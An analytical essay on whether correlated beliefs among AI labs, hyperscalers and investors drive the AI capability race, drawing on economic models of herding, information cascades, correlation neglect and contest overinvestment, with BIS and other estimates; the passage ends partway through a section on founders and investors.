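# Correlated beliefs among AI labs and investors as a driver of capability races

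## The claim and how it can be tested

A capability race is a competition among developers to be the first to build more capable AI systems. One explanation of the present race is that AI companies and their investors hold correlated beliefs, meaning beliefs whose errors tend to go in the same direction, whether from copying, shared sources or shared incentives. On this account, they expect too much of AI because they take their expectations from one another, and they spend accordingly, so powerful systems arrive before safety work is ready for them. But they may also be betting at the same time because they all saw the same good evidence, or because competition forces firms to spend regardless of what they believe.

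An AI lab is a company or division that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are stand-alone companies, while Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Much of the labs' computing power comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that run very large data centers and rent out computing power. Meta is also a hyperscaler, though it uses most of its capacity itself. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Anthropic even rents from SpaceX, which trains competing models, for $1.25 billion a month through 2029, the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported.

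The suppliers are also owners, often of more than one lab. Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after the lab's October 2025 restructuring, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code*. In the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in spring 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, most of it conditional, and the chip company Nvidia invested $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). All three companies also back OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. Microsoft committed $5 billion to it and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in nonvoting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic in turn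 has promised to buy at least $110 billion of services from Amazon and about $121 billion from Google over the coming decade. Deals in which a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products are known as circular financing. Some venture capital firms have also invested in both labs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) named Sound Ventures as one of the first to do so.

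These ties give beliefs many ways to spread, but they don't prove that anyone copied anyone else's beliefs. A company unsure which lab will win has good reason to invest in each.

### Five links

The claim is a chain, and it helps to write the links out separately.

1. Labs, hyperscalers and investors draw their beliefs about AI from shared sources, including one another.
2. The copying pushes their expectations above what the evidence supports.
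3. Investment follows expectations. In particular, firms raise their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips.
4. The extra investment makes more capable systems arrive sooner than they otherwise would.
5. Developers and society have less time to test those systems and to prepare for them.

Any of these can be true while another is false. People who all read the same accurate thermometer share a source but make no common mistake. Copying alone doesn't make people too optimistic either, since they can copy pessimism as easily as optimism. An upward bias requires a further assumption, for instance that companies selling AI gain from bold forecasts. There is some reason to assume this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe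 that the firms investing most are often the ones with the most aggressive timelines. They conclude that corporate forecasts and corporate spending reinforce each other and do not count as independent confirmation.

Further along the chain, high expectations may run into physical limits. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, lists electricity, advanced semiconductors and grid equipment as growing bottlenecks in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. Data centers that do get built may mostly serve existing customers, with little effect on when the next advance comes. A boom that ends in a bust could delay that advance. A lab with more money can also hire more testers, so faster progress need not mean less thorough testing.

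The later links can also hold without the earlier ones. Even if the labs' expectations were entirely correct and nobody had copied anybody else, the race would still bring dangerous capabilities closer, and safety work would still be short of time. The situation would be worse in one respect, because the systems the labs expect really would be about to arrive. So someone can reject the charge of herd behavior and still worry about safety. The charge adds the claim that part of the race rests on a mistake and that better information might slow it.

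### Three explanations for spending at the same time

BIS reports that the five largest hyperscalers are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI-related capital expenditure from 2025 through 2026. Copying could explain why they all moved together. Economists call it herding when people follow others and give too little weight to their own information. In a special case, the information cascade, each person rationally copies earlier choices, so the later choices reveal no new information. The economist Dean Baker describes something of this kind in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026), where he argues that Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic were a vote of confidence that made other investors more willing to invest. That is plausible, but later investors also saw Anthropic's growing sales, and Baker does not separate the two influences.

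An observation that would favor copying is a firm moving its forecasts toward its rivals' forecasts by more than the facts warrant. A study of a different question shows how one might look for this. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked whether human forecasters had begun to copy AI models. He took 179 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and measured how far the crowd's forecast moved on each. The crowd did move toward the answers that AI models give (a correlation of 0.20). But those answers also tend to lie in the direction of the truth, so the movement might have been ordinary learning. Spiro therefore fitted the equation

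Δ = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + ε

where Δ is the change in the crowd's forecast, R is the distance from the old forecast to the actual outcome, and D is the distance from the old forecast to the models' answer. The coefficient β₁ captures movement toward the truth, and β₂ captures whatever pull the models exert beyond that. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073, so the apparent copying disappeared. The test was weak, however. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

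The same method could test for copying among rival AI companies by using their forecasts in place of the models' answers, at least on questions that have since been settled.

Labs and investors may hold similar beliefs because they share good evidence. Labs publish results, everyone can try the products, and executives at different organizations can read the same charts. This explanation would gain strong support if teams that could not see each other's forecasts arrived at similar numbers, and those numbers then proved about right. However, Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, because these people should agree if the evidence is decisive. It also counts against copying as an explanation, since colleagues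 have every opportunity to copy each other.

In a contest, all participants pay their costs, but only one or a few win the prize. BIS suggests that the perception that only a few firms will dominate the market may partly drive the investment race. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues say that a firm may spend because falling behind would be catastrophic, even if it hasn't concluded that transformative AI is near. Participants in a contest can collectively spend too much even if none of them is overoptimistic. *The AI investment race*, a study published by BIS, models overinvestment at around 1.5 times the efficient level. Finding a firm that kept matching its rivals' budgets even though its private forecasts were modest or had fallen would support this explanation.

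These explanations overlap in practice. Executives may have copied the belief that only a few firms will win, for example. There is also strategic complementarity, in which one firm's gain from an action rises when others take it too. A chip designer gains more from planning for faster chips if the makers of manufacturing equipment are planning for them as well. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, which the semiconductor industry adopted as a roadmap. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone in the industry saw that companies that didn't keep pace with it would fall behind. This complicates the argument that beliefs match because firms share evidence, since a forecast may come true because it was well founded or because it attracted enough investment to make it come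 true.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

When ten well-informed organizations expect the same thing, it is tempting to count ten opinions. How many there really are depends on how their errors are related. Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If the forecasters were fully independent, m of them would have an average error with variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

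m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters count as ten independent ones when r = 0, but as only about 1.6 when r = 0.6. Adding more hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.6, even a hundred forecasters count as only about 1.7.

Correlation between the labs' errors affects how far their forecasts should change someone else's. An outsider might expect some capability in 20 years and consider her guess about as reliable as any one lab's. She then learns that ten labs expect it, on average, in 5 years. If the labs' errors were independent, she should revise her estimate to a little over 6 years. If their errors were correlated at r = 0.6, she should revise it only to about 11. These figures use the standard rule of weighting each estimate by its precision, and assume normally distributed errors. Correlated forecasts are weaker evidence than independent ones, but they should still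 change her estimate considerably.

The r in the formula is the correlation between forecasters' errors, which is different from agreement. Ten meteorologists who all correctly forecast rain agree but share no error, so measuring r requires known outcomes. Spiro put 568 settled questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found a mean error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. For human forecasters he gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, which makes ten people equivalent to about three to five independent ones. I would not apply either figure to lab executives and their investors, whose most important forecasts concern things that have not happened yet.

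Averaging also does not remove a bias that everyone shares. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) treats this bias separately from correlation, in a model where each person's judgments can be wrong on average as well as correlated with other people's. Spiro's three models were both biased and correlated, since all of them overestimated how often the answer would be yes. If labs and investors share an upward bias, polling more of them will not reveal it.

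### Three expectations and two windows

"Expecting too much of AI" can mean overestimating what AI will be able to do, how much it will earn, or what shares in AI companies are worth. People often confuse these, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the lab that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. AI may well spread faster, since software needs no new wiring, but with any such lag, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Earnings are also uncertain, because even a very useful technology can earn its makers little if competition drives prices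 down.

Share values depend on expected earnings and on the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. BIS finds that this extra return has shrunk markedly for the largest American stocks since the pandemic, so prices could rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. The BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) notes that equity prices have run far ahead of pricing in debt markets. Shareholders and lenders can expect the same earnings and still differ in this way, because only shareholders gain when earnings exceed what is needed to repay the debt. A bubble exists when prices exceed what an asset's expected income can justify on the available evidence. Calling the AI boom a bubble is therefore a claim about share values, and the bubble could burst even if the labs' technical forecasts came true on schedule.

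The time available for safety work also needs to be divided into two windows. The testing window runs from when a model is ready to test until its release. The preparation window is the time left to develop safeguards before a dangerous capability arrives. A lab under pressure from a rival's launch might cut testing from two months to two weeks without changing when any future capability arrives. Or every lab might take its time testing each model while the boom made a dangerous capability arrive years earlier. A long testing window also offers limited protection if the danger begins before release, when only the lab's own staff are using the model.

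An overoptimistic forecast can still shorten the time available to prepare for a dangerous capability. Suppose the capability would arrive in ten years at an ordinary level of investment. If the industry expects it in three years, the money raised on that expectation might bring it in seven. The forecast would be wrong by four years, but safety researchers would still have three fewer years to prepare. They might make up some of that time if they believed the forecast and started early.

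## Theory: how copying others produces shared errors

People who pay sensible attention to one another can all make the same mistake. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates this with a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first person's tip favored A. That cancels her own tip, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

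Each person makes the best choice given what he or she can see. Copying harms the people further back in the line, who would have learned something if the second person had followed her own tip. Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality.

### Information cascades

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently built a model that makes it easy to calculate how often a group goes wrong. Applied to data centers, the model has firms decide one after another whether to build. They all face the same project, which is equally likely to be good or bad. It earns as much if good as it loses if bad, so a firm should build whenever it puts the chance of a good project above 50%. Each firm does its own research, which is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier firms decided but not what their research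 showed. A firm that finds the two options equally attractive flips a coin.

The first firm follows its research. If the second firm's research supports the first firm's decision, the second firm does the same. If its research contradicts that decision, the evidence is balanced and the second firm flips a coin.

Now suppose both have built. The third firm knows that the first firm's research was favorable. The second firm's research was probably favorable too, though it may have built on a coin flip. If the project is good, the chance of seeing two firms build is

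0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595

and if the project is bad, it is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

Two decisions to build therefore make the chance of a good project 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. If the third firm's own research is unfavorable, the chance falls to

(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.567

This is still above 50%, so the firm builds despite its own unfavorable research. With favorable research it would put the chance at 88% and also build. Its decision is the same either way, so the fourth firm learns nothing from it. The fourth firm therefore faces the same choice as the third, and so does every firm after it. By the same reasoning, if the first two firms both decline to build, nobody builds.

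If the first two firms make opposite choices, which happens 21% of the time, their decisions cancel out and the third firm is in the same position as the first. A cascade has therefore begun after two firms in 79% of cases, after four in about 96% and after six in more than 99%. The group eventually settles on the right choice 75.3% of the time (0.595/0.79) and the wrong one 24.7% of the time, whether the project is good or bad.

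A single firm relying on its own research would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying slightly improves the accuracy of the firms that do it. But it leaves nearly all of the group's information unused. If eleven firms pooled their research and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Copying also makes firms more likely to be wrong together. Ten firms that watch each other are all wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with about six times in a million for ten firms working in isolation. In an established cascade, the errors are identical from the third firm on, so the correlation r between them is 1 and any number of these firms counts as one opinion.

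The firms still have different beliefs about the project. Some put the chance that it is good at 57% and others at 88%, but all of them build, so their spending makes them seem to agree more than they do.

In this model, groups wrongly reject good projects exactly as often as they wrongly accept bad ones, so any bias toward accepting projects must have another source. One possible source is that companies announce the data centers they build but rarely the ones they decide against. A perfectly careful observer would allow for the unannounced decisions not to build, but a less careful one would see only the firms that are building and build too.

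A better-informed first mover can make the group worse off. Suppose the first firm's research is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Every later firm then copies the first, even when its own research disagrees, so the whole industry is right 71% of the time. If the first firm's research were also right 70% of the time, the industry would be right 75% of the time, because the second firm's decision would still reveal something about its own research. An AI lab that the others consider slightly ahead could have this effect on them.

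Some features of the AI industry fit the model badly. One is that companies can adjust some of their decisions finely. Banerjee points out that cascades depend on coarse decisions, such as whether to buy a machine that comes in only a few sizes. When people can adjust a choice finely, others can infer what they know from it. A hyperscaler with doubts can trim its capital expenditure by a tenth, and rivals will see the figure. A company deciding whether to enter the race at all has a coarser choice.

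Labs also publish research and sell products that anyone can test. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, if later firms could see earlier firms' evidence as well as their decisions, a long enough run of contrary evidence would reverse the group's choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes how learning from others can combine information efficiently but can also go wrong. But labs don't publish everything, and they have products to sell, so a rival may reasonably trust a lab's spending more than its public statements.

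Competition can discourage or encourage copying. Banerjee shows that an extra reward for being the first to choose correctly discourages it, because people gain more by being right when others are wrong. Unless the first prize is much larger than the others, a herd still forms, since a long enough line of people making the same choice eventually outweighs the attraction of choosing differently. When each person's gain rises with the number of people who make the same choice, herding becomes more likely, and if this effect is very strong, everybody chooses the same thing. AI labs have reasons to differ from one another, but they also gain from using the same chips and software as everyone else.

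Banerjee's remedy is to keep the first few people from seeing each other's choices. They then have to rely on their own information, and everybody after them can learn from it. For AI companies, this would mean making forecasts and investment plans before looking at their rivals', which is difficult when the press reports those plans widely.

### Failing with the crowd

Managers may also copy others to protect their careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who worry about their reputations in the labor market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own.

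The mechanism depends on how employers interpret failure. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, explain it with two managers who consider the same investment one after the other. Neither the managers nor their employers know which managers are able. Able managers see the same informative but sometimes misleading evidence, while the others see only noise. If both managers make the same mistake, the employer can suppose that both were able and the evidence misled them, an excuse that isn't available to a manager who makes a mistake alone.

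To put numbers on this, suppose that half of all managers are able, that the able ones' evidence is right 80% of the time, and that the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. Suppose also that the employer takes each decision as an honest report of what the manager saw. The employer starts out putting the chance that the second manager is able at 50%. Once the outcome is known, the figure becomes:

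| The second manager's decision | Same as the first manager's | Different from the first manager's |
|---|---|---|
| turned out right | 65% | 53% |
| turned out wrong | 46% | 13% |

Agreeing with the first manager is better for the second manager's reputation whether she is right or wrong. If her evidence contradicts his decision, each of them is equally likely to be right, so she does better by copying him. If the employer realizes she is copying, the employer learns nothing about her from the decision and her reputation stays at 50%, but she still avoids the risk of being wrong alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that any later managers also imitate the first. The whole industry's decision then rests on one manager's evidence, which may have been noise.

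Scharfstein and Stein thought this happens only when able managers have correlated evidence. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that correlation is unnecessary except in special cases. In the simplest version of the model, independent evidence eliminates herding only if the investment is exactly as likely to succeed as to fail. If it looks even slightly promising in advance, a manager who has seen someone else invest will follow regardless of her own evidence. Correlated evidence does make herding stronger. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which models decision makers in companies, likewise predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, and less by people whose reputations are already high. The heads of AI companies read much of the same research, which should increase herding among them, but some have reputations that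 could survive an unpopular decision, which should reduce it.

Fund managers often have a further reason to follow the crowd, because their pay may depend on how they perform against other funds or a share index. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model in which such a manager moves her investments toward the benchmark because its holdings contain information and because falling behind it lowers her pay. A manager who thinks AI shares are overpriced may therefore buy them anyway if they make up a large part of the index, knowing that her competitors will also lose money if the shares fall.

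Brandenburger and Polak show that managers who care about the current share price may make the choices the stock market expects instead of the ones their own better information suggests. This can happen no matter how many well-informed firms face a similar decision. In their analysis, this behavior wastes more information than herding among firms that simply maximize profit. If investors are convinced that a technology company should build data centers, an executive may build them even when the executive's better information suggests otherwise.

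Froot, Scharfstein and Stein show in *Herd on the Street* that speculators who plan to sell soon may try to learn what other informed traders already know, and may even study information unrelated to an asset's underlying value. Someone who buys a stake in an AI lab to sell at the next funding round needs to know what will impress the next investor, which may be a benchmark score, whether or not it predicts earnings.

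People who herd for these reasons don't have to believe what the crowd believes. A fund manager can hold AI shares while privately expecting them to crash. Investments made this way may look exactly like the result of correlated beliefs, and onlookers may then base their own beliefs on those investments.

### Counting one source several times

The firms in the cascade model understand that only the first few decisions contain information, so the hundredth firm is no more confident than the third. Real investors may not be so careful. Someone who saw ten firms build, and treated each decision as independent research that was right 70% of the time, would put the chance of a good project at 99.98%. If the last eight firms copied the first two, the correct figure is 75%.

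Correlation neglect is the mistake of counting repeated reports of one source as separate evidence. Suppose a lab predicts that some capability will arrive in 3 years. Three analysts each think it will take 9 years, but each averages that estimate with the lab's and publishes a forecast of 6. A reader who treats the four published forecasts (3, 6, 6 and 6) as independent gets an average of 5.25 years. If she knew how the analysts worked, she could recover their original estimates and would get an average of 7.5. In the 5.25 average, she counted the lab's forecast two and a half times and each analyst's original estimate only half a time.

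In a laboratory experiment, Enke and Zimmermann (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019) found that many people do not correct for this kind of overlap. They scored participants on a scale where 0 means correcting for the overlap fully and 1 means ignoring it. In the main version of the experiment, 47 people received overlapping information, and their median score was 0.68. A score of 0.68 would put the reader's estimate in the example above at about 6 years. Another 47 people received information without overlap, and their median was 0.05, so ordinary difficulty with arithmetic can't explain the result.

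Higher pay hardly helped. The median was still 0.65 when participants with overlapping information earned an average of €19 instead of €10. Simplifying the problem helped far more, lowering the median to 0.00. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants could do the calculations but approached the problem in the wrong way. Participants' beliefs changed a great deal when the experimenters drew attention to the overlap and to the independent information behind it.

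Professional investors have more experience than experimental participants and much more money at stake. Higher pay had only a weak effect on the participants, which is a reason to doubt that money alone would prevent investors from making the same error, although a difference of €9 is not much of a test. Investors also face a harder task. The participants could in principle work out how the reports overlapped, but an investor who hears the same optimistic forecast from an AI lab, a bank and a newspaper usually can't tell how much the bank and the newspaper relied on the lab.

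Correlation neglect exaggerates the shared source's optimism or pessimism. It also makes people more confident in their opinions, because ten copied forecasts seem to deserve much more confidence than one. More confident investors are likely to stake more money.

### How prices can stop a cascade

The main objection to applying cascades to financial markets is that shares become more expensive as people buy them, whereas in the data center example, building costs the same for the tenth firm as for the first. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that price changes prevent herding altogether if traders are uncertain only about how some event affects an asset's value.

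Suppose investors have the same 70% accurate research, and a share will be worth $100 if demand for AI turns out to be high and nothing if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the share starts at $50. When an investor with favorable research buys it, dealers infer that her research was favorable and raise the price to $70. If the next investor's research is unfavorable, it cancels hers, so he values the share at $50 and won't buy. If his research is favorable, he values the share at about $84 and buys. Either way, his decision reveals his research, and the price moves again. After two purchases the price is about $84, but a third investor with unfavorable research values the share at only $70, so he stays out or sells. If the price had stayed at $50, he would have bought, just as the third firm built its data center. He can still learn from earlier investors, but he can't profit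 by copying them because the price already includes what they knew.

Herding returns when traders are uncertain about more things. They may herd if they also don't know whether anything has happened to affect the value, but Avery and Zemsky find that this need not distort prices, because the market gives less weight to trades made during the herding. Serious mispricing becomes possible when traders are also unsure how good other traders' information is. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a market in which some investors know a great deal, others know almost nothing, and nobody knows how many there are of each. If most are poorly informed, people may copy early buyers in the mistaken belief that they know something. This could easily happen with AI shares, since outsiders can't tell whether a large buyer has learned something inside a lab or is following everybody else. However, Avery and Zemsky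 expect the mispricing to be short-lived.

Their argument also assumes that traders are rational and want to make money on the trade itself. In an experimental market included in an earlier version of Enke and Zimmermann's study, overlapping information led to predictable bubbles and crashes. Bikhchandani and Sharma also note that it is unclear how much price movements would reduce reputational herding.

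Much of the investment in AI goes to private companies, whose prices respond more slowly than those of public stocks. In a private funding round, the company typically agrees on a price with a lead investor, and the others join at that price. Someone who invests because a famous fund has already committed pays no more than the fund did. The price may jump at the next round, but that can be months away. Skeptics also have little influence on the price. They can decline to invest, but they can't easily bet against a private company, which needs only enough believers to fill the round.

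The relevant prices for a data center are those of chips, land, construction and electricity. When one firm's decision to build makes AI look more promising to its rivals, these prices don't automatically rise enough to cancel the advantage of copying that firm. They do rise when supplies run short, which makes copying more expensive for latecomers, but a shortage of transformers is weak evidence about future demand for AI. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider the fixed-price model unsuitable for shares but possibly reasonable for foreign direct investment in countries with fixed exchange rates. A data center is more like that kind of investment than a share.

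The objection is therefore strongest for the shares of listed companies and much weaker for private funding and construction, which affect the pace of AI development more directly. But share prices can still affect construction. If executives do what shareholders expect, as in Brandenburger and Polak's model, shareholders' mistakes can influence what companies build.

### How a cascade breaks

A cascade of rational firms is easy to break because it contains little information. Suppose a thousand firms have built data centers because the first two did, and then a public report concludes that the project is bad. Everyone knows that such reports are right only 60% of the time, so this one is weaker evidence than any single firm's research. A firm with favorable research will still build. Before the report, a firm with unfavorable research would have put the chance of a good project at 57% and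 built. It now puts the chance at 47% and declines. Firms' decisions depend on their own research again, so other firms can learn from them. If the project is bad, most firms' research is unfavorable and refusals soon accumulate. A report that was right more than about 88% of the time would stop even the firms with favorable research.

Having a thousand firms does not change this calculation, because only the first two added any information. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that comes from penalties for dissent or from strategic complementarity. That kind of conformity grows stronger as more people join. They also describe a village in New Mexico where growers took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. By 1947, 60% of the growers had adopted it, but two years later only 3% were growing it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted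 worse. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) apply rational herding to whole economies to explain why new technologies have repeatedly set off massive investment that ended in a severe downturn.

Because cascades are fragile, public information can overturn a wrong one. In a version of the model where each firm's research is right 75% of the time, a thousand firms end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time without any public information. With one public disclosure on average, this rises to 86%, and with ten, to 98%. But a very unreliable report released before any firm has decided can do harm. It can influence the first firm's choice so much that the second firm learns less from that choice and ends up worse off, despite having the report. This danger disappears once a cascade is under way, because firms' decisions have already stopped providing information.

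An independent test of AI systems could be such a disclosure, and so could a cheap rival model like the one the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025. If AI investment rests on a rational cascade, moderately bad news should make some firms reconsider. If investment continued despite a lot of bad news, that would suggest another cause, such as strong private evidence, long-term contracts or the fear of losing a contest.

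It could also point to correlation neglect. The investor who counted ten copied decisions as ten separate pieces of research put the chance of a good project at 99.98%. If she had the same report but her own research was unfavorable, she would lower her estimate only to 99.93%.

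## Theory: overinvestment with and without mistaken beliefs

Firms that know exactly what a technology is worth, and copy nobody, can still spend too much on it. Suppose n equally capable firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend R expects a profit of

Vx/(x + R) − x

It keeps adding money until one more dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra chance, which happens when VR/(x + R)² = 1. If all the firms are alike, R equals (n − 1)x, and each firm spends

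x = V(n − 1)/n²

With five firms and a prize of 1,000, each firm spends 160, for a total of 800. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected profit is 40. Two firms would spend 500 in total, and ten would spend 900. The prize is the same size whatever they spend, so if the five firms agreed to spend 1 each, their chances of winning would stay the same. But a firm that secretly broke the agreement and spent 10 would win 71% of the time.

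If all five firms overestimate the prize by 50%, each spends 240, and together they spend 1,200 to win something worth 1,000. Total spending exceeds the true prize when every firm overestimates it by more than 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of firms. This threshold is 25% for five firms and 11% for ten, so the more firms compete, the smaller the shared error needed.

The effect of overestimating the prize depends heavily on whether the firms share the error. If only one of the five overestimates it, and the others can foresee that firm's budget, it spends 367 while they cut back to 122 each. Because its rivals cut back, the overconfident firm wins 43% of the time and makes an expected profit of 61, more than the 40 it would make if it judged the prize correctly. When all five are overconfident, none cuts back, and each expects to gain 60 but loses 40 on average.

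If four of the five firms in the simple contest overestimate the prize and the fifth does not, the fifth does best to spend nothing. The other four spend 1,125 between them, so the fifth firm's first dollar would raise its expected winnings by only 89 cents. This counts against the idea that competition forces firms to spend regardless of what they believe about the prize.

A firm may stay in the race to protect an existing business. Suppose each firm also owns a business worth 500, such as a search engine, which will become worthless unless the firm wins. Each firm now has 1,500 at stake, so it spends 240, the same amount it would spend if it had no such business and overestimated the prize by half. Someone who saw only the budgets could not tell whether the firms were protecting existing businesses or overestimating the prize.

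### How much of the AI race is excess

The simple contest model overstates the waste, because spending on AI also makes the prize larger. More computing power serves more customers and may produce better systems. Some of the investment is therefore worthwhile even if firms make it to beat each other. Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* tries to separate the worthwhile part from the excess, using a model in which firms compete over time for a few dominant positions. The model's numbers come from company accounts and disclosed deals.

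The resulting conservative baseline estimate is that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so about a third of the money is excess. Where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall, the ratio rises to about three, and two-thirds of the money is excess. This is probably because new capacity then mostly takes customers from rivals rather than serving new ones.

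Firms in the model also commit money before they know how productive AI will be, because they want a head start. This makes a bust more likely. The BIS warns that firms short of electricity or chips may sign long contracts to secure future supplies, and that these contracts would leave them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

Debt makes the bust deeper. AI hardware is specialized, so the natural buyers for a struggling firm's data center are other AI firms, which are likely to be short of money at the same time. Suppose a data center cost 100 and its owner borrowed 60 of that. The lender is repaid in full if the data center sells for 70, but loses 20 if several owners have to sell at once and the price drops to 40. Circular financing spreads the damage, because a supplier that owns part of a failing customer loses both the sales and the value of its stake. Rungcharoenkitkul finds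 that one firm's failure spreads more easily when the network of deals is more concentrated.

BIS used the model to estimate the whole sector's surplus, defined as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service, at different levels of investment. The surplus shrinks as capital expenditure rises, and it can become negative in the bad scenario, in which AI turns out half as productive as hoped and some of the financing deals unravel. According to *The AI investment race*, only a strong productivity result can sustain the boom.

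These estimates assume that a few firms will take most of the market. If half a dozen labs can share it profitably, firms have less reason to race and the excess is smaller. Overoptimism about the prize would add to the excess created by the contest. In the simple formula, the two effects multiply because each firm spends in proportion to what it thinks the prize is worth.

### The fear of being left behind

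Investors can also crowd into a technology because they will later have to compete with richer people. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) model rational, risk-averse investors who put so much into a risky technology that they may expect to lose money on it.

A housing market shows how this can happen. Suppose a house in some town costs whatever the average resident has. Everyone starts with $100,000 and can put it into a new technology that is equally likely to turn it into $180,000 or $10,000. The average result is $95,000, so this is a bad investment. But if everyone else invests, a resident who keeps her cash can afford a house only if the technology fails. If it succeeds, houses cost $180,000 and she has $100,000. Investing loses her 5% on average, but it insures her against being priced out, because she can buy a house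 either way.

In the model, the pressure arises because people can't fully trade what they will own or earn later, so they have no better way to insure themselves. They care about their neighbors' wealth only because they will be bidding against those neighbors. A companion paper, *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (2008), applies the idea to competition over future investment opportunities, and finds that people herd into risky securities even when the bubble will probably burst and cost them a great deal. Venture capital funds are in a similar position. A fund that stays out of AI while its rivals make fortunes may be outbid for every good deal in the following decade, whereas if it invests and AI fails, its rivals will have lost money too.

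Like a fund manager who follows the crowd to protect her career, someone who invests for this reason needn't share the crowd's optimism.

### Reasonable bets that look foolish later

A boom followed by a crash is weak evidence that anyone made a mistake. Suppose a company will be worth $1,000 billion if its technology transforms the economy and $50 billion if the technology is merely useful. Investors put the chance of transformation at 20%, so they value the company at $240 billion. Encouraging results then raise the chance to 50% and the value to $525 billion. Later results lower the chance to 5%, and the value falls to about $98 billion. The price more than doubles and then falls by about four-fifths, even though the technology works and every investor judges the evidence correctly throughout.

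Pástor and Veronesi (2009) made an argument of this kind. According to the summary in Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), learning about a new technology can produce high prices that later fall even when the technology is real. Such an episode looks like a bubble only in hindsight, and it isn't one by the definition used here, because the evidence available at the peak justified the price.

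In the herding model of Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, the boom and bust also starts with bad luck, when investors receive overly optimistic initial information about an unproductive technology.

Looking at many booms can help distinguish bad luck from error. If investors are taking reasonable risks, their gains should make up for their losses over many cases, and nobody should be able to predict the losses from facts known at the time. Predictable losses would suggest error but not prove it, because investors who are unusually comfortable with risk will knowingly accept lower returns. Economists have had this argument about initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. IPOs come in waves, and the companies that join a wave tend to do worse afterward than comparable older firms. Some researchers blame irrational investors, while Pástor and Veronesi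 attribute the pattern to changes in the return that investors require for bearing risk.

### Founders and investors who read each other

A shared error can grow as it passes between founders and investors. *Wall Street and Silicon Valley* (Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan, 2021) models this in three stages. Founders first decide whether to start a company with a new technology. Those who start one then sell shares to outside investors, and the price determines how far they can expand. Finally, everyone finds out how profitable the technology is.

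Each founder has a private source of information, whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's, and a source common to all founders, which contains an error, ε. Angeletos and colleagues suggest that this shared error could come from industry events, a common social network, or venture capitalists who back several of the founders. A founder combines the two sources, giving weight b to the common one, and starts a company if the result is good enough.

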